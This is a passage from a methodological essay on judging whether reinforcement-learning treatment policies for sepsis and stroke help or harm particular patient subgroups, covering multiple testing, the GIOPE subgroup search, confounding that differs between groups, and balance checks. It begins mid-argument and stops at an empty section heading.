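A woman of 82 with obesity belongs to the strata "women", "over 80" and "BMI over 30". If she and similar patients happen to do badly, all three estimates fall together. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid in this case, but they are stricter than necessary, because 12 overlapping strata don't offer 12 separate chances of a false alarm. Resampling can measure how much they overlap:

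1. For each stratum, estimate the difference in gain between its patients and everybody else, with a standard error.
2. Take a bootstrap sample of whole patients, so that each keeps all of their characteristics, and estimate the differences again.
3. For each stratum, subtract the original difference from the new one and divide by the standard error. Record only the largest absolute value across all strata.
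4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The value that only 5% of these maxima exceed is the new threshold for z.

With 12 independent tests, this threshold would be about 2.86, almost the same as Bonferroni's. If all 12 strata contained the same patients, it would be 1.96. The threshold for real strata lies between these values. The analyst can also add and subtract the threshold times the standard error from each estimate to get confidence intervals that all contain their true values in 95% of studies.

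A simpler alternative is to repeatedly shuffle characteristics among patients, which removes any link with the gain, and record the largest z each time. But shuffling also gives every stratum the same spread of scores, which is wrong if overlap is much poorer in older patients than in younger ones. The bootstrap avoids this assumption, but it is unreliable for strata where only a few patients received the treatment the policy recommends.

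### Should a search for harm be corrected?

A Bonferroni correction makes a test more likely to miss real harm. Suppose a policy lowers survival in one group by 4 percentage points, and the estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points. A one-sided test at the 5% level would miss the harm 15% of the time. After a Bonferroni correction for 12 groups, it would miss the harm 49% of the time.

Correcting for multiple tests may also prevent very few false findings of harm. If the other 11 groups each gain 3 points, with the same standard error, uncorrected tests would wrongly report significant harm in one of them in fewer than 2 studies out of 1,000. A test for harm has a 5% error rate only when a group's true gain is zero, and the rate is much lower when the group benefits. An interaction test, however, has a 5% error rate whenever two groups gain equally, even if both benefit.

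A false alarm about a subgroup may deny patients a beneficial therapy, as Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) warn in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*. Whether to accept that risk depends on how much the group could gain or lose. Suppose a policy will either raise a group's survival by 3 percentage points or lower it by 4. On expected survival alone, a hospital should withhold the policy from the group if the probability of harm exceeds 3/(3 + 4), or 43%. If the hospital considers a death that the policy causes three times as bad as one that it would have prevented, the limit is 3/(3 + 12), or 20%. The limit does not depend on how many other groups are tested, although their results can help to estimate the probability of harm, as they do in shrinkage.

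How much to correct for multiple testing also depends on how people will respond to a signal. If they will read the patients' charts or collect more records, a false alarm does little harm and an uncorrected test is reasonable. If they will exclude all patients over 80 from a treatment that helps most people, the evidence should be stronger. Segal, Varadhan and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effect in Real-World Data*. They allow researchers to worry less about multiple comparisons when looking for new subgroups, but require control of the overall error rate when researchers want to confirm one. One of their examples is canagliflozin, a diabetes drug. In pooled trials, treated patients had more genital infections, and the infections began earlier in women. A later Ontario study of drugs of this type confirmed the higher risk but found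 no important difference by sex, though Segal and colleagues have reservations about its statistical methods.

A claim that the policy benefits every group needs no correction for multiple testing. It requires a significant gain in each of the 12 groups, and a study is unlikely to pass all 12 tests by luck if even one group doesn't benefit. The difficulty is power, because if each test has an 80% chance of success and the estimates are independent, the chance of passing all 12 is 0.8¹², or 7%.

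### Tests that nobody counts

A study that reports 12 strata may have involved far more than 12 comparisons. In their sepsis experiments, Luo and colleagues combined 10 policies, 9 performance measures, 13 sets of patients, 3 rewards and 5 random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. They did this openly, to show how much the choices matter. Four of the policies came from reinforcement learning and five of the measures estimated policy value, so these alone, with the three rewards, gave 60 possible results per set of patients for each random seed. A team that tried a small part of the same grid could publish its most favourable results without intending to mislead.

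The choice of estimator alone can reverse a conclusion. One of the policies always gave the maximum dose of both fluid and vasopressor, which no doctor would do. With a reward derived from an early-warning score, clinicians had a value of −4.39. The maximum-dose policy's value was −4.62 under weighted importance sampling, slightly worse than the clinicians', but −0.19 under a doubly robust estimator, far better than theirs. Under the doubly robust estimator, all ten policies, including one that chose at random, had higher values than the clinicians.

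The choice of reward also affects which policy looks best. Luo and colleagues counted how often each policy came first on a measure. One reinforcement learning algorithm came first most often with the early-warning reward, and another did with a reward for survival alone. When the reward used an organ failure score, every reinforcement learning policy came first less often than a model that simply imitates clinicians. In ISIS-1, a trial of the heart drug atenolol, the star sign that appeared to benefit similarly depended on the outcome counted. The benefit was significant only for people born under Leo when investigators counted deaths in the first two days, but only for Scorpio when they counted deaths in the first eight days.

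Luo and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning did better than imitation in some groups of patients. In the clearest example, a group whose risk scores fell quickly but unevenly, one algorithm had an estimated value of −1.9, against −3.0 for the imitation model and −3.4 for clinicians. This group is one of 12 subsets, so at least one impressive result was likely. The subsets also depend on how patients' risk changed during their stay, which treatment can affect. Luo and colleagues suggest grouping patients by their initial state as an alternative.

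An analyst can limit hidden tests by choosing one reward and one estimator for the main result and reporting the others alongside it. A loss in older patients that appears in 14 of 15 combinations of reward and estimator is more convincing than one that appears in a single combination. However, the 14 results are not independent, because every combination uses the same patients.

### Choosing a policy on the data used to judge it

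Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a policy, none of them better than clinicians, and estimates each version's gain with an independent error of 2 points. On average, the version with the best estimate will appear to beat clinicians by 3.7 points. When the estimates come from the same patients, their errors are correlated, which reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it.

Learning a policy from the same records is a more extensive search, and it can distort comparisons between subgroups. For example, a learning algorithm might choose among 25 equally effective treatments by picking the one with the best recorded survival in each group. In a large group, where each treatment's average has a standard error of 2 points, the chosen treatment will look about 4 points better than the rest. In a group with a ninth as many patients, the standard error is 6 points and the chosen treatment will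 look about 12 points better. The policy helps neither group, but on its own training data it would seem to help the smaller one three times as much.

The remedy is to divide the patients before any learning starts. Luo and colleagues used 70% for training, 15% for choosing settings and 15% for the final test. The analyst should make every choice, including the reward, the estimator and the policy version, using only the first two parts, and should use the last part only once. With this split, a subgroup of 300 patients would have only about 45 in the final test, and very few of those may have received the treatment the policy recommends, so a fair test of a small subgroup often needs records from other hospitals.

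### Deciding in advance

Pre-specification means writing down the analysis before seeing the results. For a learned policy, a useful plan specifies the final version of the policy, the reward, the estimator, the subgroups and their cut-points, the smallest effective sample size for which a result will be reported, and the method of correcting for multiple comparisons. It also separates the few comparisons that will support conclusions from those that will only suggest ideas. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, a 2026 review of studies that pool patient records from several trials, also recommends that protocols state the expected direction of each difference.

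Predicting the direction of a subgroup effect is harder for a learned policy than for a drug, because the policy's recommendations come from an algorithm. But an analyst can compare those recommendations with the recorded treatments in each group without looking at outcomes in the test data. If the policy would give people over 80 much more intravenous fluid than they received, and earlier trials suggest that these patients tolerate fluid badly, the analyst can write down a prediction of harm and then test it.

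Analysis plans written in advance are also less convincing for old records than for new trials. Many sepsis policies are learned from MIMIC, a family of public databases from a Boston hospital that researchers have analysed for years. A hypothesis specified before a new analysis of these data may still come from someone else's results in the same patients.

Schandelmaier and colleagues developed ICEMAN, the instrument named in their paper's title, to judge how believable a claimed subgroup difference is. They drew 36 candidate criteria from 150 publications, and a group of 15 people reduced them to five core questions for a randomised trial:

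- Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference?
- Does earlier evidence support it?
- Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
- Did they test only a few characteristics, or allow for the number in their analysis?
- If the characteristic is continuous, did they avoid arbitrary cut-points?

Each question has four possible answers. For the interaction test, the p-value determines the answer, with thresholds of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005. The user then rates the claim's overall credibility from very low (a probability below 25% that the difference is real) to high (above 75%). The p-value counts no more than the other answers. The star-sign result would therefore score badly despite its p-value of 0.02, because it had no earlier evidence behind it, no predicted direction, and dozens of alternatives.

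ICEMAN's developers call its thresholds arbitrary. They don't know how well the ratings predict which differences are real, because researchers rarely try to replicate subgroup findings. ICEMAN is for rating claims that subgroups differ, so it can't support a claim that a policy benefits all of them equally. None of its five questions covers confounding, because randomisation takes care of that in a trial. Segal and colleagues consider it unclear whether ICEMAN is sufficient for observational records.

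*The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) recommends risk modelling, which reduces the number of comparisons. The analyst combines many baseline characteristics into one prediction of the outcome, without using treatment as a predictor, and then compares the treatment effect across, say, four levels of predicted risk. This single analysis replaces a dozen separate subgroup analyses. The alternative, effect modelling, directly estimates how the treatment effect depends on each characteristic. Kent and colleagues warn that effect modelling tends to produce false or exaggerated differences, and their panel of 16 experts limited its recommendations for this method to cases with highly credible earlier evidence.

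Later evidence supports their caution. Selby and colleagues, using criteria adapted from ICEMAN, judged 20 of 23 claims from risk models credible (87%), but only 10 of 31 from effect models (32%). Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which favours a single characteristic with cut-points fixed in advance. Stronger evidence comes from trials without an overall benefit, where researchers who fitted effect models claimed to have found differences in 11 of 12 cases. The reviewers considered only three of those claims credible.

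For a learned policy, the prediction would be the risk of death under clinicians' current care. Comparing patients by this risk could reveal that a policy helps only the sickest, but it can't replace comparing men and women. If a policy helps men and harms women, and both have the same range of risks, the average gain will be the same at every level of risk.

The two sets of guidance differ on what to do when the average effect is near zero. Kent and colleagues advise caution, since false positives are then likely. Segal and colleagues would still look for differences, because a null average may conceal one group that benefits and another that is harmed. The advice from Segal and colleagues seems better when searching for harm from a learned policy, if the analyst treats any result as a hypothesis to be tested.

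### How GIOPE searches for subgroups

Planned strata can miss a harmed group that nobody thought of. Keramati and colleagues built an algorithm, GIOPE ("group identification in off-policy policy evaluation"), to look for such groups. GIOPE grows a decision tree, starting with all patients and trying splits on baseline characteristics, such as age above or below 70. It keeps the split that most reduces a loss, which measures how poor a grouping is, and then repeats the process within each part. It stops when no split reduces the loss further, and the remaining parts are the groups.

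Ideally, the loss would be the average squared difference between each patient's true gain t and the estimated gain of that patient's group, T̂. Nobody can observe t, but it drops out of the calculation. In a group with an average true gain of T, expanding the square gives the average of t², plus E[T̂²] − 2T × E[T̂]. Averaged over all patients, the t² part is the same for every grouping, so it can't affect which one is best. If T̂ is unbiased with variance V, then E[T̂] = T and E[T̂²] = T² + V. The remaining part is therefore V − T², which equals 2V − E[T̂²]. Averaging over patients gives a loss that the data can supply:

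loss = −(average of T̂²) + 2 × (average of V)

The T̂² term lowers the loss for groups whose estimated gains are far from zero, and the variance term raises it for groups whose gains are uncertain. Suppose all patients together have an estimated gain of 1 point with a variance of 1, so the loss is −1 + 2 = 1. Splitting them into equal halves doubles the variance in each half. If the halves have gains of +4 and −2, the average loss falls to −10 + 4 = −6, and the algorithm makes the split. If the gains are 1.5 and 0.5, the average loss rises to −1.25 + 4 = 2.75, and the algorithm keeps the patients in one group.

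This criterion is lenient. For two equal halves, the loss falls whenever the gains differ by more than √2 (about 1.41) standard errors. Chance alone produces a difference that large in 16% of comparisons, and the algorithm may try hundreds of splits. An accurate variance estimate is therefore crucial, but the usual one can fail badly.

The estimated gain for a group can have a small standard error even when the records contain almost no information about how its patients would fare under the learned policy. For example, a group might contain 50 patients who all survived, each with a reward of +1. One has an importance weight of 0.5 and the rest have weights near zero. GIOPE estimates the group's gain as the average of (w − 1) × R, which is −0.99. Because the 50 values hardly vary, the ordinary standard error is only 0.01, and the policy seems almost certain to harm these patients.

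Keramati and colleagues replace the ordinary variance with the upper limit described earlier, M² × (1/ESS − 1/n). In the example, the largest reward M and the effective sample size are both 1, so the standard error becomes 0.99 and the apparent harm is no longer convincing. Write U for this limit. They also add a penalty for groups whose gain or loss is too small or too uncertain to be useful:

penalty = max{0, α − (|T̂| − c√U)}

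Here α is the smallest gain or loss that clinicians consider important, and c sets how many standard errors to subtract as a safety margin. With α = 0.05 and c = 1.2, a group with an estimated loss of 0.30 and a standard error of 0.10 has no penalty, because 0.30 − 0.12 exceeds 0.05. A group with a loss of 0.10 and the same standard error has a penalty of 0.07. The complete loss is

loss = −(average of T̂²) + 2 × (average of U) + C × (average penalty)

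where C controls the strength of the penalty. Finally, GIOPE uses one set of patients to find the groups and another to estimate their gains. The split that looks best among hundreds usually owes part of its apparent effect to luck, and new patients don't share that luck. The separate data correct the size of the estimates, but they don't prevent the algorithm from proposing groups that are no different from the rest. GIOPE has no explicit correction for the number of splits it tries or for the number of groups it reports.

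### What GIOPE found

Keramati and colleagues tested GIOPE on 50,000 simulated sepsis patients, using the two similar policies described earlier, where the new one was better on average but worse for people with diabetes. GIOPE identified the harmed diabetic patients. With up to 13 decisions per patient, the versions of the algorithm produced very different numbers of groups:

| Version | Average number of groups |
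|---|---|
| Ordinary variance, no penalty | 26 |
| Variance limit, no penalty | 5 |
| Variance limit and penalty (GIOPE) | 4 |

Most of the improvement came from the variance limit. The versions that used it also had confidence intervals that contained the true gain more often. GIOPE's estimates were more accurate than those of a causal forest, a method for single decisions that averages many trees, but both methods did worse as the number of decisions grew. The simulator had only four vital signs and a marker for diabetes, so the search was much easier than one in hospital records.

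The test on real data used a sepsis cohort from MIMIC-III, with 14,971 patients in the training set and 44 characteristics. Keramati and colleagues made the new policy resemble clinicians' decisions to avoid a tiny effective sample size, but the effective sample size was still only 146.8. The average gain was 2.43, which they describe as an increase in the chance of survival. The policy's value of 65.33 suggests rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, in which case a gain of 2.43 would mean that survival rose by 1.2 percentage points. Under their variance limit, the standard error of such an estimate could be as large as 8 reward points, so even the average benefit is uncertain.

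GIOPE divided these patients into five groups. Three seemed to benefit, and the paper concludes that the other two would probably be harmed. It advises caution because importance sampling adds noise both when the algorithm forms the groups and when it estimates their gains. The result is a reason to examine those two groups more closely, but not good evidence of harm.

They also evaluated a policy that used vasopressors more often than clinicians did. Three groups seemed to do worse under it, all with an organ failure score (SOFA) above 1, and an intensive care specialist agreed that sicker patients might be at more risk from this change. Agreement after the fact is weaker support than a prediction, since experts can often explain a result once they have seen it. A SOFA score above 1 also hardly singles out the sickest patients, because the scale runs from 0 to 24 and the usual definition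 of sepsis already requires a rise of at least 2 points.

### Other ways to search

GIOPE extends the causal tree, which Athey and Imbens introduced in 2016 for single treatment decisions. An "honest" causal tree also uses one set of patients to form the groups and another to estimate their effects. But its loss uses the ordinary variance, much like the version that produced 26 groups in the simulation. This is less of a problem for one decision, because the weights vary far less than they do after 13 decisions.

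Chernozhukov and colleagues proposed an alternative to searching for cut-points. As Acharya and Yener describe it, the analyst trains a model to predict each patient's benefit, sorts other patients by that prediction, and estimates the average effect at each level. For a learned policy, the averages could come from doubly robust scores. Suppose the model predicts gains from −3 points in the lowest fifth of patients to +9 in the highest, but the measured gains in new patients are 1.0 and 3.1, each with a standard error of 1.6. The measured gap is 2.1 points, with a standard error of 2.3, compared with a predicted gap of 12, so there is not yet good evidence that the model can identify who benefits. This method takes one comparison instead of dozens, and poor predictions don't bias the averages. However, a clinician can't recognise a patient in "the lowest fifth", so the analyst still has to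 describe who is in it.

*MOSIC* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) searches for a single group with the largest average benefit. The group must have a minimum size and contain only patients who had a reasonable chance of receiving either treatment. MOSIC enforces these limits during the search, whereas earlier methods typically estimate everyone's benefit first and apply such limits afterwards. Chen and colleagues used two intensive care datasets to look for the patients who benefit most from steroids. When they measured benefit as days without a ventilator, MOSIC's groups gained about as much as those from other methods, but 25–40% fewer characteristics were out of balance between treated and untreated patients, which made the estimates more trustworthy. In another test, they limited the share of patients with severely reduced consciousness, for whom steroids may be risky. That share fell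 from 15% to 3% with no visible loss of benefit.

MOSIC handles one decision between two options, so it can't evaluate a policy that acts every few hours. Using it to search for harm would also require reversing its goal, to find the group with the lowest gain. Even then, it would leave out patients who almost always received the same treatment. If a learned policy recommends something different for these patients, they may be at the greatest risk, but searching the existing records can't determine whether they are.

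Repeated analyses of the same trial data often disagree about which patients benefit. Selby and colleagues describe two teams that applied causal forests to the same two blood pressure trials, where only one team found that the treatment effect varied among patients. Acharya and Yener cite a comparison across three trials in acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, in which the conclusions often changed with the algorithm or even its random seed. An analyst can check for this by repeating the search with different seeds and on different halves of the data, and recording how often the same patients are placed in the harmed group.

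The strongest check is to test the group in other patients. Nine of the ten effect models that Selby and colleagues found credible had passed such a test, usually in another trial. For a learned policy, the analyst can fix the definition of the suspected group, then run one interaction test on records from other hospitals. That test needs no correction for the hundreds of splits searched to find the group, because the analyst did not use the new patients' records in that search.

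## Can bias make the benefit look different between subgroups?

More records, even from other hospitals, make a subgroup's estimated gain more precise, but they don't remove bias if clinicians everywhere choose that group's treatment for reasons they don't record. If such reasons distort the estimated gain equally in two groups, both estimates are wrong, but the difference between them may still be right. The difference is biased when confounding is more severe in one group than in the other (Mathur, Smith and colleagues, 2022, *E-values for effect heterogeneity and approximations for causal interaction*).

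### Unrecorded reasons for treatment

Suppose a drug has no effect on survival. Mortality is 60% in frail patients and 20% in others, whatever their age, and the records don't show who is frail. Because they worry about side effects, clinicians give the drug to only 20% of frail patients, but to 80% of the rest. A learned policy would give it to everybody. With 1,000 patients in each age group, the records would show:

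| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Frail (not recorded) | 500 | 100 |
| Deaths, everyone | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |
| Deaths, patients who received the drug | 140 of 500 (28%) | 156 of 740 (21%) |
| Apparent gain from treating everyone | 12 points | 3 points |
| True gain | 0 | 0 |

Clinicians followed the same rule in both age groups, but frailty is more common in the older group, so leaving it out of the records biases the estimate more there. An interaction test would show a 9-point difference, and a larger sample would only make that difference more statistically significant. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025) call such estimates "precisely inaccurate" in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*.

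The direction of the bias depends on what the policy recommends. If the policy withheld the drug from everybody, the estimate would come from the untreated patients, who are mostly frail in the older group. The policy would then seem to reduce survival by 12 points in older patients and 8 in younger ones.

Rhee's study of a Korean stroke registry probably contains a real example of such bias. Among patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, the rate of recurrent stroke was 1 percentage point higher in those who received anticoagulants than in the others (p = 0.019), even after statistical adjustment. Randomised trials have shown that these drugs prevent strokes in such patients. Rhee attributes the result to doctors giving the drugs to patients with more severe strokes, and to a comparison group of 527 patients that was too small for a reliable correction.

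### Unequal treatment of women and men

Euronews reported in September 2026 that women are less likely than men to be offered surgery or strong painkillers for the same condition (*Women offered less intensive treatment than men for same conditions*, 2026). The report was based on a University of St Andrews review of 41 papers published between 2018 and 2023 (O’Malley, *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders*, 2026). Of the 38 papers that analysed past patient records, 33 found a significant difference in treatment between men and women, as did 25 of the 29 that adjusted for several patient characteristics at once.

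These counts show that differences are common, but not how large they are or why they occur. According to Europa Press's *Una revisión de más de 1.100 estudios detecta diferencias en la atención* (2026), almost none of the studies pointed to a guideline that recommends different treatment by sex, so it is unclear whether clinicians had good medical reasons for treating men and women differently.

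That open question is crucial for a policy evaluation. If clinicians withheld a drug from some women for no medical reason, treated and untreated women would be similar, and the estimated gain in women could be nearly unbiased. It could also be larger than the gain in men, because the policy would correct a real shortfall in care. *Women in Scotland do not receive equal treatment to men*, from the University of Aberdeen, describes a possible shortfall of this kind in preventive drugs after a heart attack.

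But suppose clinicians gave a useless drug to half of all men at random, and to women only if they looked very ill, which wasn't recorded. If half of the patients of each sex are very ill, and mortality is 40% among them and 10% among the others, overall mortality is 25% in each sex. Mortality is also 25% among treated men, but 40% among treated women. A policy of treating everyone would seem to make no difference to men and to lower women's survival by 15 percentage points.

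Unequal diagnosis can distort the comparison before treatment begins. Europa Press mentions studies in which doctors often attributed women's symptoms to anxiety. If a doctor mistakes a woman's heart attack for anxiety, she never enters a heart attack dataset, so the women in it may be those with the clearest or most severe symptoms.

### Measurements that are less accurate in one group

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and it tends to read too high in people with dark skin. Suppose two patients both have a true oxygen saturation of 88%, but the device shows 92% for the one with dark skin and 89% for the other. A policy that gives oxygen when the reading is below 90% would treat only the patient with the 89% reading.

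Whether the evaluation can detect this harm depends on how clinicians used the reading. If they relied on it alone, the records contain what determined treatment, and importance sampling within the group can still give the right answer. A model shared by all patients would fail unless it included skin colour, because it would predict the same survival for everyone with a reading of 92%. Hospitals rarely record skin colour, and race is a crude substitute. If clinicians also acted on laboured breathing that they didn't record, the evaluation has unmeasured confounding, mostly in patients whose readings were misleading. A reward based on oxygen readings makes the problem worse, because it can count dangerously low oxygen as a success.

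Risk scores can have the same problem. Pulse Today reports on a study of 420,781 European patients with a common type of heart attack or unstable angina. The GRACE score, which doctors use to estimate the risk of death, was less accurate in women and underestimated their risk. As a result, women were less likely to receive early invasive treatment. If a policy's state contains only the score, the policy treats a woman and a man with equal scores as equally ill. The state should also include sex and the measurements used to calculate the score.

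Errors in comorbidity codes put patients in the wrong group. Suppose a policy raises the average outcome score by 3 points in 600 patients without chronic disease and lowers it by 4 points in 400 patients with chronic disease, but 120 of the 400 have no diagnosis code because they rarely see a doctor. The group recorded as having no disease then contains 720 patients with an average gain of 1.8 points. This average hides the harm to the 120 misclassified patients, and people with poor access to care are the most likely to be misclassified this way.

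Missing data can also make a group look healthier than it is. Staff may not weigh a patient who is too ill to move, so an analysis by BMI that drops patients without a weight may lose many of the sickest. A separate row for "BMI unknown" keeps these patients in the analysis. In the Korean registry, about 4,900 patients admitted since 2018 had no recorded outcome at three months, and Rhee left them out. Their strokes were more severe on average than those of the remaining patients (6.8 against 4.0 on a scale from 0 to 42). A measure of change in the first 24 hours was missing for about 80% of patients, and each missing value counted as zero in the reward.

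### Prognosis in the reward

Rhee mainly asked whether a learned policy could improve on doctors' choice of drugs to prevent clots after a stroke. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients at 20 large South Korean hospitals. The policy chooses among six treatments, mostly combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The outcome is disability after three months, measured on the modified Rankin Scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

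Rhee tested five families of learning algorithms and 14 rewards, though not every combination. With one common reward, none of the five families showed a gain over doctors. Rhee then used a single algorithm to compare rewards, with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) as the measure:

| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| Standard plus a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
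| Prognosis removed from the three-month outcome, no penalty | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
| Prognosis removed from the outcome but not the penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |

The gain fell from +0.0101 (p = 0.0002) to +0.0025 (p = 0.291) once Rhee removed baseline prognosis from the reward. For disability after one year, measured in 35,744 of the patients, the gain similarly fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004. Even the apparent gains were tiny. One point of disability corresponds to 1/6, or 0.167, so +0.0101 is 0.06 of a point, and Rhee treats a whole point as the smallest important difference.

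Severity at admission affects both the treatment a patient receives and the outcome, so a reward based on raw disability largely measures how ill the patient was to begin with. To correct for this, Rhee trained a model to predict disability from 743 baseline characteristics, excluding treatment, and used only the difference between the predicted and actual outcomes as the reward. Suppose one patient has a predicted disability score of 4 and ends at 3, while another has a predicted score of 0.5 and ends at 1. The raw rewards of −0.50 and −0.17 favour the second patient's treatment, but the adjusted rewards of +0.17 and −0.08 favour the first patient's. With the adjustment, the correlation between the reward and initial stroke severity fell from −0.52 to −0.05.

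In theory, this adjustment shouldn't change the gain of a fixed policy. An evaluation compares two policies in the same patients, so their prognosis at admission cancels when one policy's value is subtracted from the other's. If the estimated gain changes anyway, the evaluation model may have failed to separate the effect of prognosis from that of treatment. This failure would be worse in groups with more severe disease, where prognosis influences the reward more, so it could produce a false difference in benefit between old and young patients.

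However, the two rewards differed in more than prognosis. The formulas in the paper show that the adjusted reward also dropped an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery. The algorithm must also have learned a different policy, because the effective sample size (ESS), which depends on the policy and not on the reward, rose from 0.21% to 2.5% of the cohort with the adjusted reward. These changes may explain part of the fall in the gain. The negative result in the fourth row, where the policy seems significantly worse than doctors, also suggests that none of these estimates is very stable.

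The p-values are also too small. Each comes from 15 estimates made on overlapping sets of patients, and Rhee's correction for the overlap raises the standard error by only 12%. The usual correction for 15 such estimates would more than double the standard error. The p-value for the +0.0101 gain would then be about 0.04 instead of 0.0002, and the standard reward's +0.0069 would be far from significant.

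### Could the adjustment remove a real benefit?

Rhee calls the adjustment a stress test rather than an estimate of the treatment's benefit, because it may also remove some of the real effect. Suppose 90% of a group of similar patients receive a drug that lowers disability by 1 point. The model's inputs don't include who received the drug, but its predictions for these patients will be 0.9 points lower because most of them did. A treated patient then appears to do only 0.1 points better than predicted.

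Rhee measured the loss by adding artificial treatment effects to the data and trying to recover them. The adjustment removed 24–26% of each effect, and a separate calculation gave 27%. Correcting for this raises the gain in the third row from +0.0033 to +0.0045, which is still less than 3% of a point of disability. The correction assumes that the treatment effect is the same in everyone, and a subgroup analysis can't rely on that assumption.

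The loss can also differ between groups. Suppose a drug has the same real benefit of 3 points in two groups, and half of the patients in each receive it. In the first group, doctors choose at random. In the second, they give it to 90% of patients with one condition and 10% of the rest. If the analyst subtracts predicted outcomes and then simply compares treated with untreated patients, the estimated benefit is 3 points in the first group but 1.1 in the second, so the adjustment creates the kind of false difference between groups that it was meant to remove.

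### Subgroups in the Korean registry

Rhee's results by age and sex are for statins, not for the learned policy as a whole, although 57% of the disagreements between the policy and doctors involved statins. One model predicted disability with a statin and another without, and the difference between them is the estimated effect. A negative number means less disability. The number of patients without a statin is calculated here from the prescription rates:

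| Group | Patients | Received a statin | Without a statin | Estimated effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 65 | 11,882 | 92.0% | about 950 | +0.023 |
| Men 65–74 | 7,511 | 91.6% | about 630 | −0.066 |
| Men 75 and over | 7,824 | 89.5% | about 820 | +0.009 |
| Women under 65 | 4,764 | 89.7% | about 490 | +0.014 |
| Women 65–74 | 4,191 | 90.3% | about 410 | −0.072 |
| Women 75 and over | 8,802 | 87.5% | about 1,100 | +0.014 |

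Statins seem to help only patients aged 65 to 74, which makes little medical sense. Rhee attributes the pattern to extrapolation, since few patients went without a statin. The published interval for women aged 65 to 74, −0.080 to −0.064, is far too narrow. Even if baseline characteristics explain 70% of the variation in disability, as in Rhee's prediction model, the average for about 410 untreated women has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 points. The published intervals seem to measure how much predictions vary among patients rather than how wrong the model could be.

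A separate regression found significant interactions of treatment with sex (p = 0.002) and age (p < 0.001), but it adjusted only for age and sex, not for stroke severity. Its results also conflict with the table. In the regression, statins help patients over 75 by 0.22 points more than those aged 65 to 74, but in the table they help the older group by 0.08 points less. The benefit also differs between the sexes by 0.165 points in the regression, compared with 0.001 in the two-model method. At least one of the methods must be badly wrong, and the small p-values don't show which.

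The estimated effect of statins was 4.6 times as large in severe strokes as in mild ones, and Rhee proposes a trial to test this. A policy evaluation by a less reliable method also found a larger effect in severe strokes, with a gradient of 3.4. But both results come from the same registry and may share the same bias. Doctors may not start a statin in someone they expect to die, which would make statins look most effective in severe strokes. The cohort also includes 744 patients who died in hospital. If the registry counts them as discharged without a statin, this would exaggerate the benefit further. Rhee found no such gradient for recurrent strokes, which these treatments are meant to prevent.

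Differences between hospitals were even less stable. At first, the policy seemed to offer more benefit at hospitals whose doctors disagreed with it more often (correlation −0.495, p = 0.027), but with the adjusted reward the correlation was only −0.026 (p = 0.915). Because there were only 20 hospitals, the 95% interval around the second correlation is wide, from about −0.46 to 0.42, and a moderate relationship is still possible.

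Rhee concludes that there is no evidence of bias against any demographic group, because the uncertainty is uniform across age and sex and has the same cause everywhere. The data don't support this argument, since the number of untreated patients ranges from about 410 to 1,100 across subgroups, and average stroke severity ranges from 3.0 in women under 65 to 5.3 in women over 75. Similar statin rates also don't imply similar confounding, because doctors may have different reasons for not prescribing a statin to a 50-year-old and to an 85-year-old. The analysis also used neither the learned policy nor the adjusted reward, so it can't show whether the policy would put any group at a disadvantage.

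### Checking balance within each group

A balance check tests whether weighting has made patients who received different treatments comparable. For a learned policy, the analyst can compare the weighted patients who received the recommended treatments with their whole subgroup. If older patients have an average organ failure score of 8 at the start, but those who received the recommended treatments have a weighted average of 6, the policy's estimated survival is probably too high for older patients, because those patients were less sick to begin with.

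Balance is hard to achieve over long treatments. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, examined it in widely used sepsis data, with the usual 25 treatment options and up to 18 decisions per patient. In held-out patients, weighting improved balance for only the first two decisions, or the first four when they considered only fluids, with five dose levels. They conclude that either such studies have a high risk of bias or the available balance measures are too noisy to assess them.

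Capping the weights made balance look better than it was. Over a long stay every patient's weight reaches the cap, so all patients count equally, as they would without weights. Self-normalised weights had a similar problem, because few patients shared any one sequence of treatments. An analyst should therefore check balance with uncapped weights and stop at the decision where those weights become unstable.

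Spear and colleagues didn't examine subgroups, where small numbers of patients make the check harder. A common limit is a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. With an effective sample size (ESS) of 10, chance alone very often produces larger differences, and if the true ESS is slightly smaller, it does so more than half the time. The ESS must be about 60 for chance alone to exceed the limit only 5% of the time.

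A balance check also can't detect frailty that nobody recorded, although Spear and colleagues present it partly as a test for hidden confounding. Weights based on the correct treatment probabilities balance the recorded variables whether or not there is a hidden confounder. In the frailty example, every recorded variable could be perfectly balanced while the 12-point error remained.

### Negative controls

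A negative control is an outcome that the treatment can't have affected but that shares its hidden causes with the real outcome. If the hidden cause is frailty, one candidate is the number of hospital admissions in the year before treatment. Suppose older patients averaged 1.5 such admissions, but those who received the recommended treatments averaged 0.9 after weighting. The policy can't have prevented the previous year's admissions, so these patients must have been healthier from the start. If the two averages are equal in younger patients, the larger estimated benefit in older patients is suspect.

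The analyst has to leave the control out of the models at first, since weighting on it would hide the bias it is meant to detect. Finding no sign of bias is only partly reassuring, because past admissions may reflect frailty but not, for example, a family's wish to limit treatment.

If the control reveals a problem, the analyst can add past admissions to the recorded state as a stand-in for frailty. Inoue and colleagues recommend including such stand-ins, along with any pre-treatment variable that affects the treatment, the outcome or both. They exclude variables that affect the outcome only through treatment (which doctor was on duty may be one), because adjusting for these can make hidden confounding worse.

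### How strong would the hidden factor have to be?

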